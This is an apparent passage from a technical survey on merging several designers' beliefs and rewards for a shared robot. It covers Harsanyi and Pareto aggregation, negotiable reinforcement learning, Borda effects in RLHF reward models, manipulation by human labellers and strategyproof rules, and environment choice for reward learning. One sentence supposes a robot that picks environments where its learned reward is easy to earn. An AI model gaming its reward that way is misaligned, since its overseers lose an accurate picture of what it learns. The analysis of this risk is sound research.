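Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring one rule to work for every possible set of members. If the members' beliefs or values differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects Pareto indifference must take its beliefs or its values from one member. A stronger Pareto condition usually makes even that impossible. Exceptions exist when some members' beliefs or values are combinations of the others'.

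The bridge example shows why. Harsanyi's reasoning, applied to whole plans, requires the robot to average the designers' expected values, which makes crossing worth +0.5. With equal weights, outcome A then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.3 if the bridge is dry and −0.3 if it is wet, so the robot would prefer A on dry days and B on wet days. No single belief and utility function can produce this pattern, because a probability can shrink an outcome's value but cannot reverse its sign.

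### Agreement for opposite reasons

One reply is that the robot should not always respect unanimous wishes. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015, Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and hope that it will. The others want to keep their traditions and expect only a little convenience from the bridge. Mongin calls this agreement spurious and argues that it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. It gives no reason to refuse either, since people's reasons conflict and the organisation has no principle for choosing between them.

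*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because their beliefs contradict each other.

The same objection applies to the robot crossing the bridge. Whatever the weather, one designer gains 0.9 and the other loses 1.1, so if their scales are comparable, crossing always does more harm than good. Once the designers knew the weather, one would withdraw support. But gamblers who bet against each other through a bookmaker also lose money as a group, and many people think they are entitled to. Whether the robot should cross therefore depends partly on whether it is merely an instrument of the designers or shares responsibility for the outcome.

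Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker condition: the group must be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are indifferent and agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's beliefs are a linear combination of its members' beliefs and its values are a linear combination of their values. For example, if everyone gives rain a probability of 50%, everyone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it does not. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must give rain 50%. The theorem does not specify the weights, and the robot can stay off the bridge without violating the condition.

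Mongin objects to this solution too. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other ball is white too. If both say 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both balls were white and the total is even. The linear pool gives 10%, whereas the product rule, applied to all four combinations of draws, correctly gives 100%. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the right conclusion themselves, so the objection applies only when some information remains private.

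*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) combines values linearly but beliefs geometrically. Given a weak Pareto condition and continuity, this is the only way a group can both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the bridge example, the geometric pool also gives each of the two states a probability of 50%, so the robot stays put if values are weighted equally.

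Other researchers let people hold a range of beliefs or leave some options unranked. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the full Pareto principle remains harder to satisfy than earlier results suggested, even when people can leave options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each have several plausible beliefs, and applies Pareto conditions only where their tastes agree. Under one such condition, the group must hold a range of beliefs wide enough to reflect every combination of its members' beliefs.

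*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) distinguishes the epistemic problem of what a group should believe from the ethical problem of how it should weigh its members' welfare. There is no reason for one theorem to solve both. For a shared robot, this suggests merging beliefs about the bridge by whichever rule is most accurate and weighing the designers' values separately. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes refuse a plan that all the designers want.

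### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Andrew Critch, Stuart Russell and Nishant Desai instead keep the Pareto principle and ask how a robot must behave to satisfy it. In their answer, negotiable reinforcement learning, the robot gives more weight to the wishes of designers whose beliefs have better predicted its observations.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 points and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects, by their own beliefs, 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing.

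A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot match this policy. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, divides the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. Even at the two boundaries, where two options tie, it cannot do as well as the policy. The colour has no effect on what Alice or Bob wants, so a robot with fixed weights has no reason to allocate the cake by colour.

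In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights wⱼ, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

Σ wⱼ Pⱼ(o | a) Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o, a, action].

Here o is everything the robot has observed, a is everything it has done, and Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that designer j assigned to those observations given those actions. The robot calculates each designer's expected utility, Eⱼ[Uⱼ], using that designer's own beliefs. If the designers have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

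Suppose the robot can see the bridge before it decides whether to cross. If it starts with equal weights and the bridge is dry, designer 1's weight rises to 0.8, because designer 1 gave a dry bridge an 80% chance and designer 2 gave it 20%. Crossing now scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = +0.5, so the robot crosses. If the bridge is wet, designer 2 gets the larger weight and the robot also crosses. With fixed equal weights, it would not cross in either case.

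Small differences in prediction compound quickly. If designer 1 gives each of ten observations a probability of 60% and designer 2 gives each 40%, weights that start equal become 98% and 2%.

Critch's proof treats the robot as a single agent that is unsure which designer is right about both the world and what is worth wanting. The probability it assigns to each designer starts at wⱼ and is updated by Bayes' rule, as the weights of a linear pool can be. So a compromise between designers with different beliefs behaves like a belief, but one about pairs of a world model and a utility function. Critch describes this as a fiction that mixes "is" and "ought". A designer gains weight by predicting accurately, but that accuracy is not evidence that the designer's wishes matter more.

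In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the idea in a small grid world in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The robot served two people, whom they call principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where every move succeeded, the robot first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal had given such a run a probability of only 17%, so the run multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by about six. In a world where moves could fail, a single failure reduced the first principal's weight to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

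### Would the designers accept it?

Before the robot starts, each designer expects to gain from the agreement. Critch and Russell think such agreements could make sharing a system more attractive than building competing ones, including for rival nations. But the loser may want to leave once the robot has settled the bet. Desai and colleagues measured this by simulating the future reward the losing principal would expect at each step. In the world without failures, the second principal's estimate fell sharply when the robot turned towards goal 1.

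A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one. The reviewer also doubted that people would or could state their beliefs precisely enough. Pareto optimality does not require fairness, since, as Critch points out, a policy that serves only player 1 is also Pareto optimal. The designers still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare the deal with what they could get alone.

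The charge of spurious unanimity also applies, since Alice and Bob each expect 27 points only because they disagree about the colour of the cake. Whatever its colour, giving it all to one person produces 30 points in total, while sharing it produces 40.

Such disagreements may also be less common than the theory implies. Critch assumes that the designers know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge. Designers with a common prior should therefore exchange information before they agree on shifting weights, and may then need only Harsanyi's fixed weights. Shifting weights suit parties whose priors differ and who would be willing to bet against each other.

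### One reward model for many people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often fit one reward model to comparisons from many annotators and train an AI system to score well on it. This treats differences between annotators as noise in a single person's answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Siththaranjan and others with showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

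In the usual reward model, response a beats response b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(u_b − u_a)), where u is a response's score. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the model ranks responses by how often they win on average, which is the Borda order.

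Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If they answer without error, the win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Everyone prefers B to C, so C is never the best choice, but if the developers remove C from the data, the model scores A highest instead.

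B may still be the better response, because it has the higher total utility if the 60 people only slightly prefer A and the other 40 detest it. A has the higher total if the 60 care a great deal and the 40 hardly mind. The pooled data look the same in both cases. Even a 60% win rate for A over B could mean that everyone values A about 0.4 points more and answers noisily, or that 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

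Developers can avoid this problem by recording who made each comparison. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each annotator a separate reward function and aim for the policy with the highest average reward, which is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. Others maximise the reward of the worst-off person or group. In the earlier example, if nine people want speed and one wants care, hurrying averages 0.9 points and the middle course 0.6. Maximising the average therefore means hurrying, which gives the tenth person nothing, while maximising the worst-off person's reward means taking the middle course. Both methods assume that people answer honestly.

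Keeping a separate estimate of each person's preferences requires enough data from each of them. Suppose each person's weight for some feature is either +1 or −1, with even odds at first. If the system becomes 95% sure that one person's weight is +1 and 60% sure that another's is −1, their expected weights are +0.9 and −0.2. The first person then has 4.5 times as much influence on the average, even though it counts both people equally, because the system is more certain about the first. Counting the second person more heavily would only amplify a guess, so the system should ask that person more questions.

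## When a designer can gain by misreporting

If the cook and the carpenter know that the robot merges what they tell it, each has a reason to exaggerate. Even two designers who want the same thing may have a reason to exaggerate if neither trusts the other's judgement. How much they can influence the robot by exaggerating depends on the merging rule.

### What a lie can achieve

Suppose two designers hold the kitchen and workshop posteriors as their own beliefs, and each reports probabilities to the robot. The kitchen designer wants the merged belief to match their own, (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). If both are honest, the linear pool with equal weights gives "speed" 0.375. If the kitchen designer claims to be certain of "speed", the pool gives it (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525. The kitchen designer cannot raise it further, because a reported probability cannot exceed 1.

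Under the geometric pool, the kitchen designer can get exactly the belief they want. With equal weights, the merged belief is proportional to √(q(θ)p₂(θ)), where q is the kitchen designer's report and p₂ is the workshop designer's. Setting this proportional to the kitchen designer's true belief p₁ and squaring both sides gives

q(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)² / p₂(θ).

| | speed | care | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, squared | 0.4900 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
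| Divided by the workshop report | 9.8000 | 0.0036 | 0.2500 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.975 | 0.0004 | 0.025 |

If the designer submits the last row, the merged belief is (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), the same as if the workshop designer had not reported. The product rule is just as vulnerable. To get the same merged belief under that rule, the designer must submit a report proportional to p₁p₀/p₂, where p₀ is the common prior. That report is (0.961, 0.005, 0.034), which is slightly less exaggerated than the last row.

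The workshop designer can lie too. The kitchen designer believes that "speed" is 14 times as likely as "care" but, under the geometric pool, reports odds of 14³, or 2,744 to 1. The workshop designer's best reply is to report odds of 14⁵, about 538,000 to 1, for "care". Each further reply raises the exponent by two, and no pair of reports satisfies both designers.

Designers can exaggerate less when they write proxy rewards than when they report probabilities, because the robot responds only to the behaviour a proxy produces, not to the size of its reward values. A designer can still write a proxy for behaviour they do not want, or more proxies than the evidence justifies.

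### Why no useful rule prevents it

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule non-manipulable if no source can move the merged probability of a proposition closer to its own by misreporting while the other reports stay fixed. They prove that such a rule either always copies the same source or sometimes overrules a belief that all the sources share. The only exception is when the sources assign probabilities to a single proposition and its negation, so the result already applies when there are three possible rewards.

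The proof first shows that the merged probability of "speed" can depend only on the probabilities the sources give to "speed". Suppose the kitchen source changes its probabilities for "care" and "both" but leaves "speed" at 0.70, and the merged probability of "speed" rises from 0.40 to 0.45. A source whose true belief is the original report could then gain by submitting the new one. If the merged probability falls instead, a source whose true belief is the new report could gain by submitting the original. The merged probability of "speed" must therefore stay the same.

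This is eventwise independence, which leaves only the linear pools if the rule also preserves unanimous beliefs.

Non-manipulability also requires that the merged probability stay the same if a source revises its own probability to match it. Otherwise, the source could gain by reporting its old probability instead of the revised one. For example, if the kitchen source revised its probability for "speed" from 0.70 to the linear pool's 0.375, the pool would drop to 0.2125. Reporting 0.70 would bring the pool back to 0.375, the probability the source now holds. Only a linear pool that gives one source all the weight meets this requirement.

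Dietrich and List's result applies to the product rule even though the rule does not always preserve unanimous beliefs. They note that their proof requires the group to respect a consensus only when every source is completely certain about everything, and the product rule meets this requirement. The kitchen designer's lie also shows directly that the rule is manipulable.

The theorem is about opportunities to manipulate, not incentives. Under the linear pool, the kitchen designer can claim certainty to move the merged probability of "speed" closer to their own, but this also moves "both" from 0.25, which matches their own, to 0.125. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the designer cares about. If they want to minimise the squared distance between the merged belief and their own, claiming certainty is the best report. If they judge the merged belief by its expected logarithmic score,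 the best report is about (0.91, 0, 0.09). The theorem holds without any such assumption about preferences, so it can't be used to predict what a designer will do.

Dietrich and List find the difference somewhat reassuring. To exploit an opportunity, a person must know enough about the other reports, work out a good lie and be willing to tell it, and some people care about answering truthfully for its own sake. The first two conditions look easy to meet here. Under the linear pool, a designer only has to guess that the merged probability will be below their own. Under the geometric pool, a designer needs the other designer's whole report to work out the perfect lie, but can then do so with one line of arithmetic.

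### Averages and medians

*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* instead defines a rule as strategyproof if no source can bring the merged belief closer to its own by misreporting. It measures closeness by the Aitchison distance, which is the ordinary distance between two beliefs' lists of log probabilities after subtracting each list's mean.

In these coordinates, the geometric pool is a weighted average. If source i has the true belief xᵢ and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, it can make the average equal xᵢ by reporting

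(xᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ) / wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other sources. The kitchen designer's lie is the case with two sources and equal weights. Because this lie reduces the distance to zero, it works under any measure of distance.

*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* points out that the smaller a designer's weight, the more extreme the report they need to make the merged belief match their own. This gives large groups a practical defence. Suppose one designer with the kitchen belief faces nine with the workshop belief, all with equal weights. The lone designer would have to claim odds of 14¹⁹ to 1, or about 6 × 10²¹ to 1, for "speed" over "care". If the robot rejects odds above 1,000 to 1, the designer can only lower the merged odds of "care" over "speed" from 8.3 to 5.4.

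The paper's Theorem 9.5 states that with three or more outcomes, no continuous rule that treats all sources alike and preserves unanimous beliefs can be both externally Bayesian and strategyproof. This happens because two types of rule conflict. A mean-type rule uses the size of each report, so a source can pull the result by reporting a larger number. A median-type rule uses only the order of the reports. If the kitchen designer's number is above the median, raising it doesn't change the median, and lowering it can only move the median further from what the designer believes.

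With two possible rewards, a belief can be expressed as a single number, such as the log odds, and the AI can merge the beliefs of an odd number of sources by taking their median. This rule is strategyproof. It is also externally Bayesian, because shared evidence shifts every source's log odds, and therefore the median, by the same amount.

With three rewards, medians taken separately for each reward may not sum to 1. Adding the garden posterior, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), to the kitchen and workshop posteriors gives median probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.25, which sum to 1.05. Rescaling them would again make each result depend on all the reports, so a designer could gain by misreporting.

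Even so, the theorem claims too much. Its proof relies on Genest's regularity conditions to exclude weights that depend on the reports, but the theorem does not list them, and without them some median-type rules qualify. For example, the robot can describe each posterior by two ratios:

| | speed / care | speed × care / both² |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 14 | 0.56 |
| Workshop | 1/14 | 0.56 |
| Garden | 3 | 3 |
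| Median | 3 | 0.56 |

Only one distribution, (0.475, 0.158, 0.367), has both median ratios. Shared evidence multiplies every entry in a column by the same number, so the rule is externally Bayesian. It is also continuous, treats the sources alike and preserves unanimous beliefs. The squared Aitchison distance is a weighted sum of the squared gaps in the logarithms of the two ratios, so a source does best when each median is as close as possible to its own ratio, and misreporting cannot bring either median closer. For these reports, the result equals a geometric pool with weights of 0.71 for the kitchen, 0.29 for the workshop and 0 for the garden, but other reports would give other weights.

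To exclude such rules, the theorem must also require that the merged odds between two rewards depend only on the sources' odds between those two. The paper imposes this condition in its main result about markets, and notes there that fair and strategyproof rules are possible without it. But without it, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice. If the robot builds the same kind of table around speed / both instead of speed / care, "speed" gets 0.587 instead of 0.475. Nothing about the owner favours either table, so whoever picks one influences the result.

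### Rewards on a scale

The choice is less arbitrary if the rewards have a natural order. "Speed", "both" and "care" could mark points on a scale from caring only about speed to caring only about damage. The robot can then take medians of cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability that the truth lies at or below each point on the scale:

| | speed | speed or both |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.70 | 0.95 |
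| Workshop | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Garden | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Each source's cumulative probabilities rise along the scale, so their medians do too and always form a valid probability distribution. Here the merged belief is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the same as the garden posterior. Rida Laraki and Estelle Varloot studied rules of this kind in 2022. These rules have a property they called level-strategyproofness, which means that a designer who wants each of the merged cumulative probabilities to be as close as possible to their own cannot gain by lying.

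A designer who cares about the middle of the scale can still gain by misreporting. The kitchen designer gives "both" 0.25, but the merged belief gives it 0.20. By reporting 0.55 for "speed" instead of 0.70, the designer lowers the first median to 0.55 and raises "both" to 0.25. The rule therefore suits a single reward weight, such as the penalty for a breakage, when designers care whether it is too high or too low. There is no obvious way to apply the rule to several weights at once.

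### When everyone exaggerates

A robot could also accept that designers will exaggerate and work out the consequences. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) study a group that averages its members' reported beliefs and then divides its wealth between investments that pay off in different states of the world. The members have the same logarithmic utility, so each wants the share invested in a state to equal the probability they assign to that state. They know each other's beliefs but do not revise their own when they disagree.

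With two states and two people, someone who believes p and expects the other person to report q will report 2p − q, or the nearest value between 0 and 1, to bring the average as close to p as possible. Suppose the beliefs are 0.9 and 0.6. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing their report, the first person reports 1 and the second reports 0.2. The average is 0.6, the more moderate person's belief. If the beliefs are 0.9 and 0.3, the reports are 1 and 0 and the average is 0.5. In general, the equilibrium average is the median of three numbers, the two beliefs and 1/2.

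With two possible rewards, when n people exaggerate to pull the average toward their own beliefs, the result is the median of their n beliefs and the fixed values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For three people with beliefs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, that median is 2/3, close to the honest average of 0.7. The robot could compute the median itself and get the same result without anyone needing to lie.

Chambers and colleagues show that, with more than two states, the equilibrium reports match the bets in a parimutuel market. In this system, used at many racecourses, bettors put their money in one pool and the winners share it. Each person stakes the same total, and the merged belief is the set of odds their bets produce.

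In the two-room example, the equilibrium reports are about (0.85, 0, 0.15) and (0, 0.85, 0.15), which give a linear pool of (0.42, 0.42, 0.15). Each designer moves probability from "both" to their favourite reward, so the merged probability of "both" falls from 0.25 to 0.15, although both designers believe it should be 0.25. Each designer's expected utility, by their own belief, is −1.11, compared with −1.08 if both had been honest. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, since returning to honesty would shift the merged belief toward the other's favourite reward. This agrees with the paper's remark that the equilibrium is efficient with two states but can be inefficient with three or more.

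### Paying for honesty

Payments can change the incentives, for example if the robot pays designers according to a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic score, a misreport lowers a designer's expected score by the sum of the squared differences between the report and their true belief. The kitchen designer would expect to lose 0.155 points by claiming certainty.

That is enough only for designers who do not care what the robot does. A designer who misreports by ε loses cε² in payment, where c is the payment per point, but gains influence roughly in proportion to ε. If that influence is worth gε, the designer does best by misreporting by g/(2c). Larger payments reduce this amount but never bring it to zero.

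A more basic difficulty is that the robot can pay for accuracy only after somebody observes the outcome, and nobody observes the owner's true reward. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) identifies this as a fundamental limit of scoring rules and prediction markets, and proposes a market-based mechanism that rewards accuracy about events that never resolve. It might work when several designers have evidence about one owner, but it is less clear how it would help when the only question is what a cook privately wants.

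Other schemes charge people for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several for reinforcement learning from human feedback, often modelled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose again that hurrying gives the cook 1 point, gentle work gives the carpenter 1 point and a middle course gives each of them 0.6. If both are honest, the robot takes the middle course. Without the cook, the carpenter would have had 1 point instead of 0.6, so the cook pays 0.4 and keeps 0.2. If the cook triples the reported numbers, the robot hurries, but the carpenter now gets nothing, so the cook pays 1 point and keeps nothing. The scheme requires money and reward to be measured on the same scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings and look for a method without them.

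### One dishonest labeller

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a dishonest labeller can compare responses using reward weights other than their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that a labeller can gain by doing this.

In one example, labeller 1 has weights of (1, 0) on two features and labeller 2 has weights of (0, 1). Response A has 0.5 of each feature, while response B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so a system that maximises total reward chooses A. If labeller 1 answers as though their weights were (1, −1), A's total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. This raises labeller 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers labeller 2's from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

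A single lie can eliminate almost all of the true reward. Suppose nine of ten labellers each value a feature of response A at 1/9 of a point, for a total of 1. The tenth gains only 0.01 points from response B, but B also has a lot of a feature that nobody values. If the tenth labeller claims that this feature is worth slightly more than 1 point in total, the system chooses B, and the total true reward falls from 1 to 0.01. This works only if the liar can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. Range normalisation would block this lie, but not every lie.

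Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method gets at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns a feedback problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. In the version that allows random choice, every strategyproof voting rule is a lottery over simple rules, each of which either always follows the same voter or only ever chooses between the same two options.

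Both kinds do badly when ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 point to them and almost nothing to the others, and all value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total reward of 9.9, while each favourite totals only about 1. A rule restricted to two options will probably miss the compromise if there are many responses. The bound cannot be improved in general, at least when no reward is negative, because following a randomly chosen labeller is strategyproof and gets at least 1/k of the best total on average.

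To do better, the researchers assume that the system can choose the amount of each feature independently of the others. Only the sign of each weight then matters, because the best policy collects as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Their method, the pessimistic median, takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. A labeller who likes a feature with a negative median cannot make the median positive by exaggerating, so honesty would always be a best strategy if the system could read the weights exactly.

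The independence assumption is the weak point, because it excludes trade-offs like the one in the third room. Suppose the robot can hurry, work gently or take a middle course, with speed and care amounts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). Three people give speed and care weights of (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0.5, 0.6). The median weights are 1 for speed and 0.6 for care, so the robot takes the middle course, which is worth 0.8 points to the first person. If that person claims a weight of 3 for speed, the median for speed rises to 3 and the robot hurries. This is worth 1 point to them but lowers the group's total from 4.88 to 4.5.

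In practice, the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The method therefore builds a range of plausible weights for each labeller and judges each policy by the worst median those ranges allow, which is why it is called pessimistic. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a small weight, so labellers may gain a little by exaggerating to protect it. With high probability, the gain is at most a constant times

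κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is large if the comparisons barely vary some feature that a policy could collect. Once n is large, asking four times as many questions halves the bound, provided the new questions cover the features as well as the old ones did.

The loss in average reward has a similar bound with two terms. One shrinks as each labeller answers more questions, although it also contains a factor of k. The other shrinks as the number of labellers grows. Its proof relies on the median of their weights approaching the mean, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 for a feature and 40% have a weight of +1. The mean is +0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people the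 system asks. A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so it also fails to reflect the strong, honest feelings of a large minority.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments, so they don't show how often real labellers would lie or how well the method would work with ordinary amounts of data.

### Choosing the questions and the moment

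A designer can also influence the merged belief without reporting a false probability. One way is to choose which propositions the robot pools.

Dietrich and List describe a partial way around their theorem, and it depends on this choice. The robot selects a few basic propositions as premises, takes the median probability of each, and calculates everything else as if the premises were independent. Suppose the premises are that the owner wants speed and that the owner wants care. Their median probabilities across the kitchen, workshop and garden sources are 0.80 and 0.40. Independence then gives a probability of 0.48 that the owner wants only speed, 0.08 that the owner wants only care, and 0.32 that the owner wants both. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that the owner wants neither, which all three sources had ruled out.

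A designer can't gain by lying about a premise if that premise is what they care about. But the kitchen designer, who gives "both" a probability of 0.25, can lower the merged probability of "both" from 0.32 to exactly 0.25 by reporting a 0.625 probability that the owner wants speed, instead of the 0.95 they believe. Dietrich and List suggest that such manipulation may be tolerable if the premises are the propositions that matter most.

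A designer can still gain by influencing which premises the robot asks about. The robot could instead ask how likely the owner is to want both things and, if the owner wants only one, how likely that is to be speed. The medians are 0.25 and 0.75, which give (0.56, 0.19, 0.25) and assign zero probability to the owner wanting neither. A designer who favours "both" would prefer the original questions, and could argue for them without lying about any probability. This tactic doesn't work on the linear pool, because regrouping the rewards never changes its result, but a designer can still shift that result by exaggerating. Where the robot uses medians, somebody with no stake in the outcome should choose the questions before anyone reports.

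A designer can also gain by choosing when to share evidence. Suppose one designer is the first to hear the owner's remark that favours "speed". In the two-room example, a linear pool with fixed weights gives "speed" a higher probability if the robot hears the remark after the merger than if every source hears it before. A designer who favours speed therefore gains by holding the remark back until after the merger, and one who favours care gains by passing it on at once.

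The geometric pool treats these two cases alike, but it gives less weight to a remark that only one designer has included in their report. A designer who favours care would therefore rather include the remark in their own report than announce it. Under the product rule, a designer acting alone gains nothing from the timing. But a designer who favours speed could tell a colleague about the remark in private, so that both include it and the robot counts it twice.

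A robot can prevent most of this by recording who saw which evidence and when, and counting each piece once. But the record doesn't help with evidence a designer never discloses. If the kitchen designer runs ten trials with the owner but passes on only the four that favour speed, and the robot doesn't know there were ten, the merged belief will be wrong even if every likelihood the robot multiplies is correct.

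## When the agent chooses which environment to learn from

So far, the robot has merged whatever evidence people gave it. It can also choose its evidence, for example by asking the owner to demonstrate a job in a particular room. A good choice reduces the uncertainty in the merged belief that affects the robot's plans. But a robot that scores itself by the reward it has learned may prefer a room where it expects to learn a reward that is easy to earn.

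### Asking about second-best options

A designer who tunes a reward until the robot behaves well in one environment reveals only which behaviour is best there. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid a night flight. She adjusts her booking assistant's reward until it picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. The assistant never picks a night flight by mistake during this process, so she forgets to penalise night flights, and it later books one.

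The paper's method instead asks Alice to choose between a few candidate rewards. One of them might lead to a $6 night flight and another to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice shows how much she minds flying at night. The robot selects the query Q with the highest expected information gain,

I(Q) = H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | Q, θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation is over the robot's belief about θ. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about Alice's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what she wanted. If Alice likes both options equally under every θ, her answer is unpredictable but the gain is zero.

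There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a list of 100, so the robot builds each query greedily, adding whichever reward raises the gain most. In simulations with 20 queries and 100 test environments, even small random queries beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Greedy queries did better than small random ones and matched a search through 10,000 random queries. But every query concerned a single training environment, so the robot could learn nothing about features missing from that environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggested choosing environments as a next step.

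### Choosing the next environment

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the same criterion to environments. The robot proposes the environment it expects to reveal most about the true reward, and the designer responds with a new proxy reward. In a simplified driving task, the proposed environments tended to be ones where the current reward failed, although the algorithm did not look for failures. One was a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, tested the method. The rewards they wrote with it led to fewer collisions and other violations than rewards written with random or crowded environments.

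The designer can write a separate proxy reward for each environment, as in independent reward design, or revise one proxy to suit every environment so far. The robot treats each revision as independent evidence about all the environments it covers, so it counts the early environments several times.

Information can also be useless. A room that reveals the owner's favourite radio station is informative, but a robot that never touches the radio gains nothing from it. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments by expected regret. Let V*(θ, T) be the best possible total reward in environment T if the true reward is θ, and let V(π, θ, T) be what policy π earns there. The robot picks the environment that achieves

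max over T of min over π of E[V*(θ, T) − V(π, θ, T)].

The policy that maximises the mean reward has the least expected regret. The robot therefore asks for a demonstration in the environment where this policy's expected regret is highest.

Suppose the robot has the product rule's belief, (0.18, 0.18, 0.64), and the owner values each thing they want at one point per unit. In one room, the robot can hurry, work gently or take a middle course that gives 0.8 units each of speed and care. It takes the middle course, which loses 0.2 points if the owner wants only one of the two, so its expected regret is 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.07. In another room, the middle course is impossible and the robot has to guess. Its expected regret there is higher, at 0.18, so it should ask for a demonstration in that room.

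With the linear pool's belief, (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), the expected regrets would be 0.15 and 0.375, so the robot would ask in the same room but have more reason to keep asking. A merging rule that makes the robot overconfident will also make it stop learning too early.

The algorithm samples rewards from the posterior, finds the environment with the highest expected regret, observes the expert there, and multiplies the new likelihood into the posterior. It repeats this until the highest expected regret is zero. At that point, the best policy for the mean reward is also optimal in every available environment under every reward the robot still considers possible. In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, the robot could move the walls, and it found all three goals after three rounds with two demonstrations each. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the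 robot never learned about the others.

For larger tasks, the researchers could not compute a posterior. Instead, they took one reward estimate from each environment visited and gave each estimate equal probability, in effect forming a linear pool. They used this pool to choose the next environment, but fitted the final reward to all the demonstrations together. The table shows how well the learned rewards worked in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's score.

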